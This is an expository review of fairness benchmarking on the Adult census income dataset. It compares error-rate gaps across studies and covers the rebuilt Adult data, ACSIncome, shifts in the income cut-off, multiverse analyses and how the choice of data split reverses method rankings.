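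The school dataset raises a more basic doubt about whether the labels are the right measure of accuracy. It has two labels for each of 856 pupils, people's guess of how the pupil would do and how the pupil actually did. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when judged against the actual results, where the methods that had looked best did worse. All the rankings on Adult and the census tasks treat the recorded label as the truth. That is more reasonable for income than for a guess, but the benchmarks can't show whether a method would do better on labels free of past discrimination.

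### Where the rankings agree

Benchmarks that include Adult date back to at least 2019, when Friedler and colleagues compared four methods across several datasets. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), they found that the results were sensitive to how they split the data into training and test sets. *FairPrep* (2019) reused part of that set-up with stricter evaluation rules and better handling of missing data, and showed that such choices can change how effective a method seems.

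Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) noticed that accuracy on Adult differed by as much as 17 percentage points between earlier papers. To address this, *FFB* standardised data preparation before running 45,079 experiments on methods that act during training. Its unconstrained network had a gap of 7.9 points in true positive rates between women and men. The paper also reports an equalised-odds figure of 14.2, which is probably the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates. That would put the false positive gap at about 6.2 points.

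| Unconstrained model on Adult, by sex | Accuracy | FPR gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 86.0% | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Han and colleagues | 85.4% | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 84.9% | 7.6 | 9.6 |

The starting gaps are well established, at 6 to 8 points for false positive rates and 8 to 10 points for true positive rates. Benchmarks agree less about how to reduce them. Among the methods Han and colleagues tested, HSIC gave the best trade-off. It penalises any statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, and had not been a popular baseline. Li and colleagues didn't test HSIC, and Han and colleagues didn't test post-processing, so neither study shows which of the two is better on Adult. Even with one model and one protocol, the gap in true positive rates in Han's study had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over 10 runs,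 which is larger than many of the differences between methods in Li's table.

Adversarial training is the clearest point of agreement. Han and colleagues found it was the only method whose settings didn't reliably control its trade-off. On Adult by sex, it overshot by 22 points in Li's figures. Simson and colleagues, who ran seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, found that it often ranked well but had sharp trade-offs between fairness and performance. Zhang and colleagues had themselves called it touchy.

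Simson's rankings are harder to reconcile with Cruz and Hardt's. No method consistently ranked first, but one that tended to rank well was learning fair representations, the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt found that this method could reach small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy. The results may differ because of what the studies compared. Simson and colleagues ranked methods on fairness and performance without first bringing them to the same gap, and a method that loses a lot of accuracy can still rank very well by gap alone. They also applied post-processing only to logistic regression, while some of the competing methods used other models. Unprocessing is meant to remove both of these errors, so the study isn't strong evidence against post-processing.

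The rankings may matter less than the number of papers suggests. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) separates the disparity no model could avoid with the given data from the part a better model could remove. It estimates the best trade-off any classifier could reach and measures five existing methods against it on four datasets, including Adult. The methods, including Hardt's post-processing, effectively reduced the avoidable part. If several methods are already near the limit, the differences between them will be small and depend heavily on the split.

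Many methods also had little effect. In a large share of Simson's runs, the scores differed by no more than one percentage point from those of an ordinary logistic regression. Simson and colleagues trained a second set of models to predict each method's effect on fairness from the properties of the dataset. One property mattered for every method, which was how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. On Adult, the relationship column makes sex unusually easy to predict, so a method's rank there may not hold on data without such a column.

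## Experiments that change the data, the split or the training run

Most benchmarks find error-rate gaps of similar size in models trained on Adult without a fairness method. But these benchmarks use the same people, the same $50,000 cut-off and nearly the same columns, so the gaps might not persist if any of these changed. Several teams have made such changes, while others have kept the data fixed and retrained the model many times.

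### Rebuilding Adult with actual incomes

Adult records only whether each person's income exceeded $50,000, so nobody can move the cut-off without going back to the original survey. Ding and colleagues did so after tracing Adult to the March 1994 Current Population Survey. That survey has more than 400 candidate variables, and Adult's documentation names none of them, so they rebuilt the table one column at a time:

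1. They searched the survey's documentation for variables that could be the source of an Adult column.
2. They translated each candidate's codes into Adult's categories by hand.
3. For every row of Adult, they looked for the closest survey record, comparing the new column and all the columns they had already matched.
4. They kept the candidate only if every row had an exact match.

Country of origin matched fully only after Russia and Guyana were recoded as "unknown". The survey weight never matched. Becker had used it as one of the filters for choosing records, so the mismatch probably explains why the rebuilt version has 49,531 people, 689 more than Adult.

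### Moving the $50,000 line

In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of all incomes but the 89th percentile of women's incomes. Ding and colleagues had the actual incomes, so they could move the cut-off in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each step they trained a small boosted-tree model and measured its gap in true positive rates between women and men. They then tried to close the gap with Hardt's post-processing and with exponentiated gradient.

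The researchers found that the size of the gap depended heavily on the income cut-off, and they concluded that $50,000 often understates the disparities. Closing the gap also reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, roughly the median income, than near $50,000. At high cut-offs, the confidence intervals were too wide to compare the methods meaningfully.

Simple counting explains much of this. Their test set had 13,755 people, about 4,560 of them women if the proportion was the same as in Adult. The table assumes an FNR of 45% for women. The 30% and 3% rows are illustrations and don't correspond to particular cut-offs.

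| Share of women above the cut-off | Women above it in the test set | 95% margin on their FNR | Women affected by a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,370 | ±2.6 points | 137 |
| 11% (the $50,000 line) | 500 | ±4.4 points | 50 |
| 3% | 140 | ±8.3 points | 14 |

A gap of 10 percentage points involves many women when the income cut-off is low, but very few when it is high. Closing the gap at a low cut-off therefore changes many predictions and can greatly reduce accuracy. If a method seems to achieve fairness on Adult with almost no loss of accuracy, this may be partly because the cut-off is as high as $50,000.

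The experiment has two limits. Ding and colleagues chose the model's settings because they worked well at $50,000, and kept them at every other cut-off. They also didn't report the FPR gap, so the results cover only half of equalised odds.

*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a later study of how anonymising data affects fairness, takes up the idea. It uses the rebuilt Adult data with the median income as its default cut-off, then varies the cut-off as a check.

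### ACSIncome

Ding and colleagues also built a replacement, ACSIncome, from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and the law requires them to answer. ACSIncome applies Adult's filters on age, hours and income and keeps the $50,000 cut-off, though users can change it. The 2018 version covers about 1.66 million people, and there is a separate dataset for each state and each year from 2014 to 2018.

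ACSIncome has ten attributes, including sex, race, occupation and marital status. Unlike Adult, it has a single "husband/wife" value in the relationship column, so that column doesn't reveal a married person's sex. Removing the sex column should therefore hide more information about sex in ACSIncome than in Adult, although detailed occupation codes still carry some.

Ding and colleagues trained unconstrained boosted trees on both datasets and compared white and black people:

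| | Rebuilt Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey year | 1994 | 2018 |
| People | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

They concluded that neither more data nor 24 years of social change had removed the disparity. The table supports that, but it doesn't show that the disparity grew. If the Adult test set was the same size as in the cut-off experiments, it contained only about 160 black people earning more than $50,000, which gives the 11.5-point gap a margin of error of about ±8 points. The $50,000 cut-off also sits lower in the income distribution in ACSIncome, where about 37% of people earn more than that, compared with 24% in Adult. The earlier experiments showed how much the position of the cut-off can affect the gaps.

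Results on the state datasets varied widely between states within the same year. Most of these results concern demographic parity between white and black people. Achieving parity with Hardt-style group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. The 2013 method for learning fair representations narrowed the parity gap by 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others.

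Ding and colleagues also trained models in California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one in all the other states. Accuracy and the gap in true positive rates could each rise or fall outside the training state. Post-processing that equalised the rates in the training state often failed to equalise them elsewhere. Some of this variation must be sampling error, since several states have few high-earning black residents, but accuracy also varied widely, and it was measured on many more people.

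Time mattered much less. A model trained on national data from 2014 lost some accuracy on each later year up to 2018, but its gap in true positive rates stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method. Four years is a short period, so we can infer little from this about a model trained on 1994 data.

### Why researchers still use Adult

Adult remains a standard test dataset five years after Ding and colleagues proposed retiring it. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists Adult and German Credit as the most commonly used datasets in software fairness research. Adult appears in 48 of the studies it covers, compared with 17 for a well-known survey of medical spending.

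The main reason researchers give for using Adult is that it is already widely used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls Adult and COMPAS canonical benchmarks, and *FairRF* (2026) includes Adult among datasets that are "widely adopted in the fairness literature". *FairRF* also has a practical reason, because it tests fairness across combinations of two sensitive attributes and only three of its five datasets record two.

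Convenience also helps keep Adult in use. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) loads Adult through AI Fairness 360 and states that its benchmark datasets need no further cleaning. Fairlearn's developers mention on their *Adult Census Dataset* page that Ding and colleagues intend their data to replace Adult, but they also describe Adult as a popular benchmark for comparing fairness methods.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) found few real datasets with more than two classes, so it splits Adult's low earners into two classes by education and keeps the high earners as a third. If education stays among the inputs, part of the task is trivial, because a model can tell the two low-earning classes apart from that column alone.

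Many researchers now test on both Adult and newer data, but differences between the two sets of results can be hard to attribute to a single cause. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) tests its method on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on California's 2018 ACSIncome data with marital status. If the results differ, the cause could be the year, the state or the attribute.

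### Missing values, merged groups and the sex column

Most of the preparation choices on Adult seem minor, and some do have little effect on the gaps. Dropping people with missing values removes 1,221 of the 16,281 people in the test file, about 87% of them low earners. If these people were spread evenly over women and men, and Zhang's unconstrained model had labelled all the low earners among them correctly, dropping them would raise the FPR from 2.5% to 2.7% for women and from 9.2% to 10.0% for men. The FPR gap would go from −6.7 to −7.3 points, a change smaller than the margin of error.

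Merging racial groups can change the measured gap far more. In the rebuilt Adult data, the gap in true positive rates between white and black people was 11.5 points. Comparing white with non-white people adds the Asian group, which makes up about 40% of the high earners in the merged category. If the true positive rate for Asian people is 58%, the same as for white people, the gap falls to about 7 points, although no prediction has changed.

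Removing the sex column has less effect than one might expect, because the relationship column remains. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained models on Adult without sex as an input and still found a clear gap.

Readers often can't tell which of these choices a researcher made. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 papers. Of the 262 that involved a prediction task, half didn't fully document which attributes the model used, and 9% lacked enough information to identify the sensitive attribute. Source code was available for 39% of the 280.

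COMPAS has six racial categories. Of the 59 papers whose treatment of race could be reconstructed, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged them and one kept the data as they were. In 53 papers, only two groups remained.

Simson and colleagues tested whether data preparation affects conclusions, using a dataset about a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Researchers had prepared it in seven different ways across nine papers. The team trained 13 ordinary models on each version, averaged the results over 10 splits and ranked the models. They calculated rank correlations between the versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, the average correlation was 0.75. For the equalised-odds gap it was 0.04, so the fairest model on one version could be among the least fair on another.

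That result mixes two kinds of change. Some versions divide people by age differently, while others switch the sensitive attribute from age to job or marital status. A model that treats age groups evenly may not treat married and single people evenly. The F1 score is calculated without regard to groups, so it was likely to be more stable. Nobody has published the same experiment for Adult, where nearly everyone divides people by sex in the same way.

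### A multiverse of 61,440 models

A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every combination of reasonable choices instead of picking one. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) brought it to fairness research in *One Model Many Scores*. They chose ACSPublicCoverage, another of Ding's census tasks, partly because they distrusted Adult's cut-off. The task is to predict whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. They used race as the sensitive attribute.

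They varied nine choices:

- whether to use race and sex as inputs
- which racial groups to drop from the training data
- whether to rescale numbers
- how to group ages
- how to group incomes
- how to encode categories
- which of four kinds of model to train
- how to split the data
- where to set the threshold

Together these made 61,440 models. The equalised-odds gap ranged from 0 to 100 points, and it was only weakly related to accuracy.

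The way of splitting the data explained 37.5% of the variation, the threshold explained 8.1%, and the combination of the two explained another 31.3%. The largest contribution from dropping race or sex from the inputs was 0.8%, in combination with three other choices.

Simson and colleagues also kept each finished model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways, for example by merging all the minority groups, leaving small groups out or testing only on people from Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the largest gap exceeded the smallest by at least 90 points. One fairly typical model had a gap of 64 points under the standard evaluation and zero under another. They warn that a dishonest developer could exploit this variation, a practice they call fairness hacking.

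The numbers are so extreme largely because the gap was measured as the largest difference between any two of nine racial categories. The smallest category made up 0.01% of the training data, so only a handful of its members can have been in the test set, and an error rate for so few people can easily be 0% or 100% by chance. This could also explain the surprising influence of the split, since each split puts different people from the smallest groups into the test set. Merging the groups removes this noise but can also hide real disparities.

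Results for women and men on Adult should vary much less than results for its five racial categories compared separately, because neither sex is a tiny group. The two smallest racial categories have fewer than 500 people each.

### FairGround and the choice of dataset

Simson and colleagues built the FairGround corpus of 2025 in response to these problems. Their software downloads 44 datasets from their original sources and prepares them all by explicit rules. By default, it keeps people with missing values and fills in the median for numbers and a placeholder for categories. When a method can handle only two groups, the software merges the groups in the sensitive attribute into a majority and a minority. Users can change these defaults, and if they report their settings, others can repeat the preparation.

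The method comparison described earlier included seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression. Each was trained on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, using five splits per combination, each with its own random seed, for 5,440 models in total.

They then looked for combinations on which the methods behaved as differently as possible. They started with one, repeatedly added the combination that correlated least with those already chosen, and stopped when the average correlation was no longer negative. In the resulting set of 22, a method's success on one dataset does not, on average, predict its success on the others. The set isn't typical, because they selected it for disagreement, but it shows that a good result on Adult alone is weak evidence that a method will work well on other datasets.

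### New splits and new training runs

With the same data and preparation, a gap still varies between random splits. For Asiaee and Aryan's AdaBoost model, the gap in true positive rates had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over 10 splits. Most of that is sampling error in the test set. With about 350 high-earning women in each test set, the gap for a fixed model would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Retraining may add a little more, but 10 splits are too few to measure how much.

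Panero and colleagues propose a method that includes both sources of variation. They draw a bootstrap sample of the data and split it into training and validation parts. Then they resample the training part many times, train a model on each resample and measure its gap on the validation part. They repeat the whole procedure with new bootstrap samples to get a distribution of gaps.

Their procedure has a flaw as written. A bootstrap sample contains some people more than once, so splitting it afterwards can put copies of the same person in both the training and test sets. The model is then partly tested on people it was trained on, which usually makes it look better than it is. Splitting the data before resampling would avoid this.

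The same mistake may explain an odd result in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025). The study asks whether an auditor could measure fairness on synthetic records, which imitate the real ones while protecting people's privacy. It reports these gaps between women and men for a random forest on Adult:

| | Original data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
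| FPR gap | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 19.3 points | 1.1 points |

The synthetic data lost almost the entire demographic parity gap, so an audit based on them would have been badly misleading. The figures for the original data are also strange, because both error-rate gaps are far smaller than in other studies. The demographic parity gap almost equals the 19.5-point difference in base rates. With such small error-rate gaps, this is possible only if the true positive rate is about 90 points above the false positive rate, which would make the classifier nearly perfect. Ordinary models reach about 85% to 87% accuracy on new people from Adult, so the researchers most likely measured the forest on the people it was trained on.

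### Which predictions are arbitrary

Cooper and colleagues asked how often retraining changes the prediction for the same person. They split Adult, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training part and trained a random forest on each, then repeated this for 10 splits. For each person in the test set they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

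B is the number of models, B₀ the number that predict "low earner" and B₁ the number that predict "high earner". If all 101 models agree, the result is 1. If they divide 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the person's prediction depends entirely on which model someone uses.

Most people in Adult had a self-consistency above 0.9. Predictions were much less consistent on COMPAS, where those for nearly a quarter of people were close to a coin toss. But in Adult the predictions for men were clearly less consistent than those for women, probably because fewer men have incomes that are easy to predict. Bootstrap samples also exaggerate the inconsistency somewhat, because each one leaves out about a third of the people, so the models differ more than they would if each used all the training data.

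To reduce arbitrariness, Cooper and colleagues took a majority vote of the 101 models and made no prediction if self-consistency was below 0.75. At least 87 models had to agree to reach that threshold. On Adult, the error rate was 17% for a single forest, compared with 8% for the people who still got a prediction and close to 40% for the rest. Men were left without a prediction more often than women. Another version, which first averaged out some of the variation, left fewer people without a prediction and had an error rate of 14%.

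The paper's main conclusion is that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers average over many models, even without a fairness method. Adult was one of two exceptions. The paper reports that on Adult, single forests had an average false negative rate of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men.

Those rates can't be FNRs in the usual sense. They would mean that the forests found about 95% of high-earning women, while other models find little more than half. They do closely match the share of all women and all men who are false negatives, which was 4.9% and 11.0% in Zhang's counts. Dividing by Adult's base rates turns them into ordinary FNRs:

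| | Published figure | Base rate | Implied FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.3% | 10.9% | 49% |
| Men | 11.6% | 30.4% | 38% |

The implied FNR gap is about +10 points, in the same direction as in other studies and near the top of their range. Retraining thousands of times therefore doesn't make the gap on Adult disappear. The same conversion raises the published standard deviation for women from 0.3 points to nearly 3.

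The choice of denominator also affects the broader conclusion. On COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report FPRs of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white ones, a gap of about 2 points. If these too are shares of each whole group, then with reoffending rates of about 49% for non-white defendants and 39% for white ones, the ordinary FPRs would be about 29% and 21%, and a gap of 8 points is hard to call close to fair. The finding that many individual predictions are arbitrary doesn't depend on the denominator, because self-consistency doesn't use the true labels.

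### When another sample reverses the ranking

Uncertainty about each method's gap carries over to comparisons between methods. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023), Barrainkua and colleagues used Adult's standard training and test files to compare a linear support vector machine with a more flexible one to which they had applied Hardt's post-processing. Both were 80.5% accurate. The gap in true positive rates was 5 percentage points for the first and 14 for the second, so the first would usually be judged better.

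They then estimated a joint probability distribution for accuracy and fairness, and found that the first method had only about a 0.3 probability of outperforming the second. Accuracy probably explains much of this apparent reversal. Two methods with the same measured accuracy each have about an even chance of being truly more accurate. If outperforming means being both more accurate and fairer, the probability could hardly exceed 0.5, however large the difference in fairness. For two finished models, a 9-point difference on Adult's test file is nearly three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the first model has the smaller gap.

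Smaller differences between methods are much less secure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark, *FairlyUncertain* (2024), as studying how uncertainty can reverse fairness rankings. On Adult, a new split alone can produce a lead of 2 or 3 points in the gap between women's and men's true positive rates. A researcher claiming such a lead should run both methods on the same splits and report the difference on each one. An unusual group of high-earning women in a split then affects both methods, so its effect on the difference partly cancels out.
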